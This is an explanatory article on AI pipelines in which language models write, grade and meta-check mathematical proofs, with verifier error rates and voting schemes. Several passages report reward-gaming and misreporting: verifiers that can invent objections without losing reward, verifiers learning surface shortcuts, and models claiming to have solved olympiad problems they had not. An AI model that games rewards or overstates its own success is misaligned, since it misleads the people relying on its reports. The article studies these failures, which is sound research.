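# AI pipelines that write, grade and re-check mathematical proofs

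## Why models are used to grade proofs, and the three roles involved

A proof-grading pipeline uses large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to write mathematical proofs in ordinary prose and then check them. A generator writes the proof, and a verifier lists its faults and gives it a score. Some pipelines add a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score. In training, the scores mark the proofs that the generator should learn to produce more often. During work on a new problem, they determine whether a proof goes back for another revision. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a prominent example, an openly released model of the same name from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

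Mathematicians could grade the proofs instead, but hardly as many as training requires. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 5,062 model-written proofs with human verdicts, took 13 judges with olympiad backgrounds four weeks to produce. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a short training run for a fairly small model. The run had 200 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem, so about 205,000 attempts needed a score.

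### What a correct answer leaves unchecked

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes attempts with high rewards more likely. In mathematics, the easiest reward to compute comes from comparing the final answer with a known one. Li and colleagues gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise in their first stage of reinforcement learning. They compared the text first, then used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and had a language model judge only the cases that were still unresolved. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this kind of automatic checking as one reason why reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026. According to Shao and colleagues, the method took models from poor results to near-perfect scores within a year on contests that grade only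 the final answer, such as the AIME, an American competition.

Such a reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is sound, though. A model can reach the right number through a harmless false step or by guessing from a pattern, and still get the same reward of 1 as for a sound derivation. How often this happens depends heavily on the model and on how strict the grading is. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), Grok 3 mini got 71.5% of final answers right, but only 6.0% of its solutions counted as correct when the steps also had to be valid. Dekoninck and colleagues had human judges read the proofs behind correct answers to recent competition problems and found smaller drops of 8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost 30% for OpenAI's o3. The two models had scored similarly on final answers alone.

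Li and colleagues tested their model on both final-answer and proof problems after each stage of training, and the results show that the two abilities changed separately. AnswerBench requires only a final answer. IMO-ProofBench Advanced has 30 proof problems, each marked out of 7, in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils.

| Stage of training | AnswerBench | IMO-ProofBench Advanced |
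|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2% | 6.2% |
| After imitating long worked solutions, checks and repairs | 59.8% | 14.8% |
| After rewards for correct answers | 77.2% | 25.2% |
| After rewards for sound proofs | 77.5% | 38.1% |

Rewarding correct answers raised the proof score by about ten points here. In the last stage, the reward came from DeepSeekMath-V2, which graded the whole argument. The proof score rose by another 13 points, while the answer score hardly changed. That gain can't all be attributed to the new reward, because the same stage also introduced practice at repairing failed proofs and repeated training on rare successes. Still, a high answer score does not guarantee good proofs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model of similar size in the same comparison, scored 92.9% on the 2026 AIME but 7.1% on the advanced proofs.

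Rewarding a model for correct answers does not always make those answers depend more on its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by cutting a model's reasoning short at different points and checking whether its answer changed. After training on answer rewards, the answer depended less on the reasoning in 19 of 40 tasks. This dependence increased reliably only in tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. The study used small models and short, puzzle-like tasks, so it is weak evidence about olympiad proofs.

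Many problems have no final answer to compare. A problem that begins "Prove that" already states its conclusion, and the solver has to supply the argument. Of the problems that Li and colleagues kept for reinforcement learning, 8,967 had an answer or other output that a program could check reliably and 16,287 did not. A laboratory with only an answer-checker would have to discard nearly two thirds of these problems.

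### The three roles on one small problem

A grader of prose proofs needs a rubric, or written marking scheme. The DeepSeekMath-V2 rubric has three levels: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a proof with a fatal error or gap. The verifier grades a proof without comparing it to a reference solution, which is a solution known to be correct. Shao and colleagues point out that people can find faults without a reference solution, and that open problems don't have one.

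Suppose the problem asks whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every positive integer n. The generator finds that the values for n = 1 to 10 are all prime and concludes that the answer is yes. Testing small cases in place of a proof is a common fault in model-written mathematics. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) lists it along with circular reasoning, added assumptions and made-up theorems.

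An answer-checker would catch this attempt because the right answer is no. But if the question covered only n = 1 to 39, the right answer would be yes, and the same bad argument from ten checks would earn the full reward.

Suppose the verifier grades the proof twice. Each run produces an objection, which is one specific fault that a verifier claims to have found. In the first run, the objection is that ten cases don't prove the claim for all the others, and the verifier adds that n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41². In the second, the objection is that n = 5 gives 71, "which is divisible by 7". The first objection is real, but the second is invented, since 71 is prime. Both runs still give the proof a score of 0, which is correct. The two runs therefore look equally good if only their scores are compared with an expert's mark, so a verifier whose reward depends on the score alone can invent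 faults without losing any reward.

The meta-verifier distinguishes between these runs. It receives the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis, and it checks whether each objection holds and whether the objections justify the score. It would pass the analysis that cites n = 40 and fail the one that cites 71. The generator needs the real objection when it revises, because that objection shows that its whole approach is wrong. If it receives the invented one, it may spend its effort on the arithmetic for n = 5 and leave the real error in place. The meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 is more useful against false rejects, where a correct proof fails because of a fault that is not there, than against false accepts, where the verifier judges a flawed proof correct. It offers no direct protection against false accepts because it does not search the proof for faults that the verifier overlooked.

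A developer can train a separate model for each of the three roles, or use one model with different instructions for each. DeepSeek combined these approaches. It trained a verifier and a dedicated meta-verifier, then trained the verifier to do both jobs. The generator started from the verifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. By the final experiments, a single model wrote the proofs and checked them.

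Using the same model to write and grade proofs can make the grading less accurate. Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge their own and each other's proofs, and three were least accurate on the proofs they had written themselves. OpenAI's o3 gave the right verdict on 76.9% of its own proofs and on 85 to 88% of the other models' proofs.

### When checking is easier than writing

All this pays off only if a model checks proofs better than it finds them. Researchers call that margin the generation-verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, note that the phrase covers several different things. Recognising the capital of France in a list is easier than recalling it, which is a matter of memory. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, which is a matter of computation: multiplying two large primes takes a moment, and recovering them from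 their product may take years. Proofs belong with the computational kind, though a prose proof lacks the quick mechanical test that multiplication provides. (Formal proof checkers such as Lean supply one, for proofs in a special language.)

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into something measurable. For a generator f and a verifier g, they define

gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f),

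where J is the average quality of the outputs. Suppose a generator writes 100 proofs of some theorem and 40 are correct. A verifier that accepts 36 of the correct proofs and 12 of the 60 flawed ones leaves 48 proofs, of which 75% are correct, so the gap is 35 percentage points. A verifier that accepts 90% of everything leaves 36 correct and 54 flawed proofs. That is 40% correct, exactly as before, and the gap is zero. A verifier can thus approve nearly every correct proof and still be worthless, if it approves the flawed ones just as readily.

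In early 2025, language models were poor at grading proofs. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found that models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 performed at or near chance when telling correct olympiad solutions from clearly wrong ones. Shao and colleagues likewise say that models trained on final answers tend to accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. They identify the lack of a gap between how well models check proofs and how well they write them as the obstacle to further progress, and they trained the verifier to create one.

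Where a gap exists, a developer can use test-time compute, the computation a system spends while solving a problem rather than during training, to get better proofs. The system can write many proofs and keep the one with the best grade, or return a proof to the generator with the objections attached and repeat. It can also run the verifier many times on one proof, on the reasoning that a proof is more likely to be valid if a long search for faults finds none.

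### From answer-checkers to DeepSeekMath-V2

Trained checkers predate reasoning models. The results from 2021 to 2024 came from models far weaker than current ones, but several of the problems they exposed remain.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a generator write 100 solutions to each school-level problem and a separate verifier pick the best. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. They labelled the verifier's training solutions by final answer alone and acknowledged that some with flawed reasoning would therefore count as correct. They also found that a small model's results got worse beyond about 400 candidate solutions, and suggested that a longer search turns up wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

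Researchers next tested whether feedback on each step would work better than feedback on final answers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that step feedback made little difference to the accuracy of the answers but greatly improved the reasoning. Among solutions with correct answers, 12.4% contained a faulty step under the best method that applied reinforcement learning directly to answers, compared with 3.8% under the best method with step feedback. The human raters disagreed so often that the 12.4% figure could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) then reported that checkers trained on step-by-step labels clearly outperformed those trained on final answers, at every amount of training data tested.

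In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) tried to do without a trained checker by having one model write an output, criticise it and revise it, up to four times. This brought large gains in tasks such as dialogue, but at most 0.2 percentage points in mathematics. The criticism was the weak part, since ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics problems amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

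Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reached a more negative conclusion in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. On a sample of 200 school-level problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the experimenters used the known answers to decide when to stop. They attributed some earlier reports of successful self-correction to this kind of help. So the models could sometimes fix an error after an outside check had flagged it.

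Invented objections also appeared earlier in models that review computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) found that longer reviews covered more of the real bugs but were also more likely to include imaginary ones.

By the spring of 2025 the leading models could do much harder mathematics, but their reports on their own work were still unreliable. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) found that models given that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad problems almost always claimed to have solved them, whereas human contestants usually know if they have failed. Dekoninck and colleagues went through more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found an admission of failure in 114.

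At the July 2025 IMO, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard working only in natural language, and OpenAI and ByteDance also announced strong results. Shao and colleagues concluded from the DeepMind result that language models could verify complex proofs.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes an outside team's pipeline that relies on prompting alone, with no further training. An existing model writes a solution, improves it, and then acts as a verifier that produces a "bug report". An optional step, an early form of meta-verification, deletes mistaken entries from the report. The model then revises the solution, and the loop repeats until the solution passes five checks in a row or the system gives up. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 in all the roles, the pipeline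 solved five of the six IMO problems. The same models had scored between 21% and 38% when each wrote 32 solutions and picked its own best. The comparison did not hold computation equal, so it does not show how much of the gain came from checking. Still, a gain this large would have been hard to predict from the self-correction experiments of 2023.

DeepSeekMath-V2 followed in November 2025 and moved the checking into training by using the verifier's scores as the generator's reward. The generator also learned to grade its own proofs by the same rubric. With a lot of test-time compute, the model solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest where the best human score that year was 90.

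## How the verifier is trained and how often it is wrong

Shao and colleagues trained DeepSeek's verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored. They first collected 17,503 problems from the contest pages of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, favouring olympiads, team selection tests and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. An existing DeepSeek reasoning model then wrote the proofs. It had no special training for this and tended to write short proofs with many errors, so the team had it revise its work over several rounds. The mathematicians scored a random sample of the proofs, spread over areas such as algebra and number theory, as 0, 0.5 or 1.

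The verifier started as a language model already trained on worked reasoning in mathematics and code. Its instructions ask it to go through the key steps and any step that seemed doubtful, explain why each is right or wrong, and then give a score. They also forbid full marks for a proof that relies on a published result without proving it. Reinforcement learning then gives each response the reward

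R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's. R_format is 1 if the response contains a fixed opening phrase and a score in the required place, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that matches the expert earns 1, a verifier that is one level off earns 0.5, and a verifier that gives full marks to a proof with a fatal error earns nothing.

The verifier also receives no reward for giving a complete proof a score of 0. The formula penalises false accepts and false rejects equally, so the mix of sound and flawed proofs in the training data strongly affects how strict the verifier becomes.

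The formula can also reward an unsure verifier most for answering 0.5, even when 0.5 is the least likely expert score. If the verifier puts the chance of an expert score of 0 at 40%, of 0.5 at 25% and of 1 at 35%, answering 0 earns 0.525 on average, answering 1 earns 0.475 and answering 0.5 earns 0.625. Answering 1 becomes the best choice once the verifier puts the chance of a complete proof above 50%. A single score of 1 can therefore mean little more than "probably complete", which is one reason to check a proof many times.

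Shao and colleagues describe the resulting accuracy only in general terms, saying that labels from the later, fully automatic process, which combines many verifier runs with meta-verification, agreed well with expert judgment. Some of their comparisons use the verifier as the judge, including one in which DeepSeekMath-V2 beats GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of 91 school-contest problems. The best evidence on error rates comes from tests of other verifiers.

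### A verifier made from a prompt

Huang and Yang instead put their standards into a prompt. They tell the model to act as an olympiad grader, check every step, and sort each fault into one of two classes without repairing it.

A critical error breaks the chain of reasoning. It may be a miscalculation or a false inference, such as concluding that A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. After finding one, the model skips the steps that rely on it but still checks independent parts of the proof, such as the other cases in a proof by cases. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete, such as swapping a limit and an integral without showing that this is allowed. When the model finds a gap, it assumes the conclusion is true and continues checking. Its report quotes the passage where each fault occurs, so the generator has a specific passage to revise.

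Huang and Yang did not measure how well the verifier works. They had the impression that it seldom missed critical errors, and that running it a few more times would very likely catch any it did miss. They also noticed that some of the gaps it reported were only slightly beyond trivial and would not bother a mathematician.

Mahdavi and colleagues, an NVIDIA-led team, later tested the same prompt, changing only its formatting. They compared it with a general prompt for checking solutions and with the grading prompt from the Open Proof Corpus. They used 204 proofs from 2025 contests, few of them correct, and took the majority verdict from five runs on each.

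| Model and prompt | Correct proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, general prompt | 95% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Open Proof Corpus prompt | 99% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Huang-Yang prompt | 45% | 94% |
| Qwen3-30B, general prompt | 100% | 18% |
| Qwen3-30B, Open Proof Corpus prompt | 100% | 23% |
| Qwen3-30B, Huang-Yang prompt | 87% | 58% |

With the Huang-Yang prompt, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted very few flawed proofs, which fits Huang and Yang's impression. But it rejected more than half of the correct ones, and on a second set of 429 proofs it accepted only 26% of the correct ones. The "only slightly beyond trivial" gaps seem to be a much bigger problem than Huang and Yang suggested, at least with this model.

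A strict prompt can be sensible for the final check on a proof but harmful as a source of rewards in training. In the Huang-Yang pipeline, a false reject usually leads to another revision, where the generator can add the missing detail. The same mistake in training withholds the reward from a good proof.

The table also shows that the same prompt can be stricter with one model than with another. Given the same instructions, GPT-OSS-120B rejected 55% of the correct proofs and Qwen3-30B only 13%. Anyone who changes a verifier's model therefore has to measure its errors again.

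### Error rates on proofs graded by experts

Judging a verifier takes two scores: the share of sound proofs it accepts (a) and the share of flawed proofs it rejects (b). Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of the two. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which drops sharply if either share is low. A verifier that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 50% and a balanced F1 of 0.

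*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. Experts with PhD-level training checked each proof in full and separated fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix. They continued past the first error because model-written proofs often contain a minor error before a fatal one.

Kong and colleagues scored each model in two ways. The first score used only the verdict, so any rejection of a flawed proof counted as correct. For the second, a meta-verifier also checked the model's reasons and the error location it gave against the experts' notes. Having the notes makes this check fairly easy, and the meta-verifier agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

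| Verifier | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected, reasons checked | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, reasons checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 54.4 | 51.0 |
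| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 55.0 | 47.9 |

The best result with reasons checked, 65.1, is a balanced F1, not the percentage of proofs the model judged correctly. Out of 100 flawed proofs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted about 29. It rejected the other 71, but for about 15 of them its reasons did not match the real fault well enough. Checking the reasons hardly changed the results for sound proofs, so nearly all of the drop in score comes from the flawed ones.

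Every model in the table is worse at catching flawed proofs than at accepting sound ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly all of the sound proofs but also more than 60% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5 was stricter but still made 112 false accepts. Two thirds of these involved faulty reasoning, such as unjustified leaps or circular arguments, and most of the rest had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument. It also made 95 false rejects, all but one because it was too severe, for instance treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error.

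These error rates come from hard cases. Kong and colleagues had a smaller model check each candidate proof several times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied, which excluded proofs that were obviously good or bad. A verifier would probably do better on an unfiltered set of proofs.

Results on olympiad problems are better, at least for the strongest models. *HARD2VERIFY* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used more than 500 hours of human work to grade every step of 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In judging whole solutions, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7%, while Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, reached 57.0%, little better than chance. The weaker verifiers failed because they marked nearly every step as correct.

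Being good at writing proofs seems to help a model mainly with catching flaws. Kong and colleagues ranked eleven models on 31 doctoral-level problems by how well they wrote proofs and by how well they judged them. The rank correlation between writing proofs and rejecting flawed ones was 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between writing proofs and accepting sound ones it was −0.49, because some of the best writers were too strict. Between writing proofs and the combined judging score it was 0.21. Eleven models are too few for precise estimates, but the results show that the best proof writer is not always the best verifier.

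Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. GPT-5 also missed more errors in Gemini's solutions than in any other model's, so Gemini's errors may simply have been harder to spot, whichever model was grading.

Human graders disagree too, which limits what any of these tests can measure. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two people grade 48 of the solutions, marking each out of 7. The two graders gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. They still agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 models tested agreed with the human marks.

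### Small verifiers and the twelve-call ensemble

A pipeline calls its verifier many times, so a small, cheap model would be attractive if it were accurate enough. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) compared four open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three sets of olympiad proofs, without giving any of them a reference solution. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a smaller gap than the difference in size might suggest.

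Naik and colleagues asked each model for a verdict on the same proof three times with the same prompt and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. The small models were less consistent than the large ones, by up to 25 points. Their false-accept rate was also 13.3 points higher on average, while their false-reject rate differed by only 1.1 points.

Two kinds of error explain many of these false accepts. Sometimes the verifier repeated the proof's bad argument and declared it valid. In other cases it identified a missing justification, made one up, and accepted the proof as if it had included that justification. The second error suggests that the model can detect the gap but treats filling it as part of verification.

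Naik and colleagues therefore asked whether better instructions could bring out abilities the small models already had. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, search for prompts that would make GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The search produced 12 prompts. At least one of them led the model to the right error in 137 of the proofs, while the strictest single prompt did so in only 108. One prompt used the gap-filling habit by telling the model to repair the proof and then reject it if it needed repairs. The exact counts are uncertain because another model wrote the error descriptions used to judge the answers, with the help of reference solutions, and the researchers checked only 15 of those descriptions by hand.

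Finding errors is only half of the task, though, and some of these prompts rejected more than a third of the correct proofs. A second search, this time for overall accuracy, led to a different set of instructions. The final ensemble makes 12 calls with eight prompts:

- A general grading prompt runs five times.
- Seven specialised prompts run once each. They include a step-by-step check, a check that every theorem's conditions hold, and a comparison of what the proof shows with what the problem asked.
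- The ensemble accepts the proof if at least eight of the 12 calls accept it.

On one of the three data sets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. The prompts had been tuned only on GPT-OSS-120B, so the improvement carried over to a different model. Putting all the instructions into one long prompt gave about the same results as an ordinary prompt.

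Naik and colleagues conclude that frontier models are not essential for checking proofs. That is reasonable for average accuracy, but less so for a pipeline that must avoid accepting flawed proofs. On IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 graded olympiad proofs, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble accepted 14% of the flawed proofs, while GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted 5%. The first prompt search had used 200 of the 1,000 proofs, which may make the ensemble look slightly better than it is.

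### What a good accuracy score can hide

A verifier can score well on a set of graded proofs without checking the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this with a rule that only looks for two strings. It rejects the proof if the problem contains the word "triangle". Otherwise, it accepts the proof if the proof contains "---" and rejects it if not. On the test portion of the Open Proof Corpus, this rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1.

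The rule works because the language models that wrote the proofs often got geometry wrong, so rejecting anything about triangles was likely to be right. OpenAI's reasoning models wrote better proofs than most of the others in the collection and often used "---" to separate sections, which made the separator a sign of a better proof. A small neural network trained on numerical summaries of the text scored 75%, higher than the rule and about five points above Claude Sonnet 4. A trained verifier could learn the same shortcuts, and its accuracy on similar proofs would not reveal this.

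Mahdavi and colleagues added a second test to look for real mathematical judgment. They chose 19 hard problems with numerical answers and, for each problem, collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, so knowing the topic or who wrote a solution doesn't help. A verifier that accepts a solution with a wrong answer has certainly made a mistake.

The verifier is Qwen3-30B, trained on about 3,000 human-graded proofs with a reward of 1 for matching the human verdict. After training, the share of accepted contest proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. On the second test, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer went from 60.4% to 62.6%, which is within the noise, so more than a third of the accepted solutions still had wrong answers. The verifier also accepted only 17% of the solutions with right answers, down from 67%, though some of those rejections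 may be fair, since a right answer can come from a bad argument.

Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the training mainly taught the verifier to be stricter and to notice signs of a poor proof, such as missing justifications, without making it much better at the mathematics. Training also reduced the differences between prompts, which fits this explanation because much of that variation was in strictness.

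Kong and colleagues' results suggest that the same need not apply to larger training efforts. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert-annotated proofs, using a reward that also took the model's reasons into account, and tested it on 94 other proofs. Before training, the model accepted 76% of the sound proofs and rejected 52% of the flawed ones. Adding annotations of difficult proofs, most of them flawed, made it too strict, so that it rejected 80% of the flawed proofs but accepted only 57% of the sound ones.

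To restore the balance, Kong and colleagues had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as sound examples. The final verifier accepted 81% of the sound proofs and rejected 77% of the flawed ones. Both figures ended higher than they started, whereas a change in strictness alone would have raised one and lowered the other. But the test was small, and the training data may have included other proofs of the same problems, so a shortcut could still explain part of the gain.

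The human labels also contain mistakes, which lower the measured accuracy of strong verifiers in particular. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined IMO-GradingBench proofs that human graders had given full marks but models had rejected, which count as false rejects. Of ten such proofs rejected by Gemini 3 Pro, eight contained a critical error that the graders had missed. Of 20 rejected by GPT-5, nine contained a critical error and nine more had minor errors. Qwen3-30B, a much weaker verifier, was wrong in 18 of 20 cases.

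When a verifier is strong enough, its disagreement with a human grade may be the human grader's mistake. Some of its apparent false rejects may therefore be proofs with flaws that the grader missed. Its apparent false accepts are less likely to be human errors, because an expert who says a proof is flawed can usually point to the flaw.

### Majority and unanimous voting

Verdicts vary from run to run, so one remedy is to check each proof several times and combine the verdicts. Majority voting accepts a proof if more than half of the checks accept it, and unanimous voting accepts it only if all of them do.

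Suppose a single check finds the flaw in a certain proof 40% of the time and wrongly objects to a certain sound proof 10% of the time. If the checks are independent, five of them give these results:

| | One check | Majority of five | Unanimous vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proof rejected | 40% | 32% | 92% |
| Sound proof rejected | 10% | 1% | 41% |

Majority voting reinforces the more common verdict, so if most checks miss a flaw, the vote will miss it even more reliably. Unanimous voting rejects a proof if even one check finds a flaw, which suits hard proofs, where few readers find the mistake. However, one bad objection is then enough to reject a sound proof. As *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) points out, extra runs under this rule can only add objections, so false accepts fall and false rejects rise as the number of runs grows.

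Experimental results mostly match the arithmetic. Huang, Tang and colleagues found that majority voting made almost no difference on 300 olympiad proofs, while unanimous voting kept improving the results as they added checks. Pandit and colleagues gained almost nothing from majority votes among up to 16 quick checks by GPT-OSS-20B, but letting the same model reason for longer in a single check raised its balanced F1 on individual steps from 59.7 to 70.9. They attribute this to each step of a proof depending on the ones before it, which makes several quick checks a poor substitute for one careful check.

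Huang, Tang and colleagues also tried to make the extra checks more useful than plain repetition. Their progressive method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error, so three rounds need at most seven checks. On all 1,000 proofs of IMO-GradingBench, GPT-5-mini rejected 82% of flawed proofs with this method, up from about 66% with one ordinary check, but it accepted 85% of sound proofs, down from 92%. Some of the human labels are wrong, so some of the rejected proofs labeled sound probably do contain errors.

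DeepSeek uses far more checks. Its search on the hardest problems stops early only if a proof passes all 64. With that many, even a weak verifier could be valuable in theory. If each check finds a flaw with probability 0.05, the probability that all 64 miss it is

0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8%. A verifier that overlooks the flaw 19 times out of 20 would still stop the proof 96% of the time.

Small errors in the other direction add up just as quickly. If each check wrongly objects to a sound proof with probability 0.02, the proof passes all 64 with probability

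0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.27.

If a correct proof had to pass 64 independent checks, a verifier that accepts it 98% of the time would still block it in nearly three attempts out of four. Requiring 64 passes is practical only if the verifier almost never invents objections, or if it invents them on the same few proofs every time.

### Shared blind spots

Both calculations assume that the checks are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find, but some real flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose that each check has a 0.10 chance of finding any given flaw in one half of all flaws and never finds those in the other half, perhaps because the model treats a false lemma as true. The average chance of finding a flaw is still 0.05 per check. After 64 checks, almost none of the first half survive but all of the second half do, so the rate of false accepts is about 50%, not the 3.8% that the simple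 formula predicts.

Repeated errors are less harmful for sound proofs. Suppose the wrong objections all fall on one sound proof in 20, and each check objects to that proof 40% of the time. The average rate of wrong objections is again 0.02, but 95% of sound proofs pass all 64 checks, where the simple formula gives 27%. When checks repeat each other's errors, unanimous voting catches fewer flawed proofs and rejects fewer sound ones than the formula predicts.

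Kong and colleagues observed something similar with their trained verifier. They compared its ordinary results with those under a rule that required eight passes out of eight.

| | Ordinary result | All eight checks must accept | Prediction if checks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs rejected | 77.0% | 85.0% | almost 100% |
| Sound proofs accepted | 81.4% | 79.4% | 19% |

The predictions in the last column assume that all proofs in the same row are equally difficult, and they are badly wrong for both flawed and sound proofs. About 15% of the flawed proofs passed all eight checks, far more than predicted. Fewer sound proofs were rejected than predicted, because the verifier mostly objected to the same ones each time. Unanimous voting was still worthwhile here, since it caught eight more flawed proofs in every hundred and rejected only two more sound ones. But going from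 eight checks to 64 would probably help much less than the formula predicts.

Using several different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for nine language models on a 1,000-item classification task that had nothing to do with proofs. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

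where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. More judges with the same correlation could never bring it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

The correlation may be higher or lower for proofs, but similar cases exist. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 attempts by the weaker GPT-OSS-120B at two hard olympiad problems. Every attempt contained a critical error, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither taking the majority of five verdicts nor showing GPT-5 a reference solution fixed this.

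GPT-5 judged 41 of the 48 attempts correctly (85%), but every proof it accepted was flawed. This happens easily when sound proofs are rare. For example, a verifier might accept 80% of sound proofs and 5% of flawed ones. If half of 1,000 proofs are sound, it accepts 400 sound proofs and 25 flawed ones, so an accepted proof is 94% likely to be sound. If only ten of the 1,000 are sound, it accepts eight of those and about 50 flawed ones, so an accepted proof is only 14% likely to be sound. A verifier that works well on easy problems can therefore be almost useless on the hardest ones, where few proofs are sound, even if its error rates stay the same.

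In training, a verifier's errors can also cluster across different proofs. DeepSeek trained with GRPO, a method in which a model makes a group of attempts at the same problem and learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the rest. If the verifier gives every attempt the same wrong score, the model learns nothing from that group. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports that one verifier's errors appear to be related within a group, and argues that adding more verifiers to a majority vote would not address this. The experiment could not separate shared verifier errors from differences in problem difficulty, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

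Changing what each check looks for seems more promising than repeating the same check. When Naik and colleagues replaced their varied ensemble with 12 runs of the best single prompt, accuracy and consistency fell, even though they picked the most favourable voting threshold after seeing the results. Checking a proof step by step is another option, but it can make the verifier reject more correct proofs. When Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B judge each step separately and required every step to pass, it accepted only 36% of the correct proofs, down from 79% when it judged each proof as a whole.

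*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a stepwise system that must confirm each flaw before rejecting a proof. Three simpler pipelines had repeatedly accepted the same invalid proof. The stepwise system found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs in the test and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. It stopped on the other three because they relied on unstated conventions.

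## How a meta-verifier checks the verifier's objections

The reward for DeepSeek's verifier, as described so far, depends on the score it gives and not on its reasons. On a flawed proof, the verifier can earn the full reward with an objection it has made up. Shao and colleagues closed this loophole by multiplying the reward by a third factor:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

Here R_score is 1 − |s′ − s|, as before, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the whole analysis, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1.

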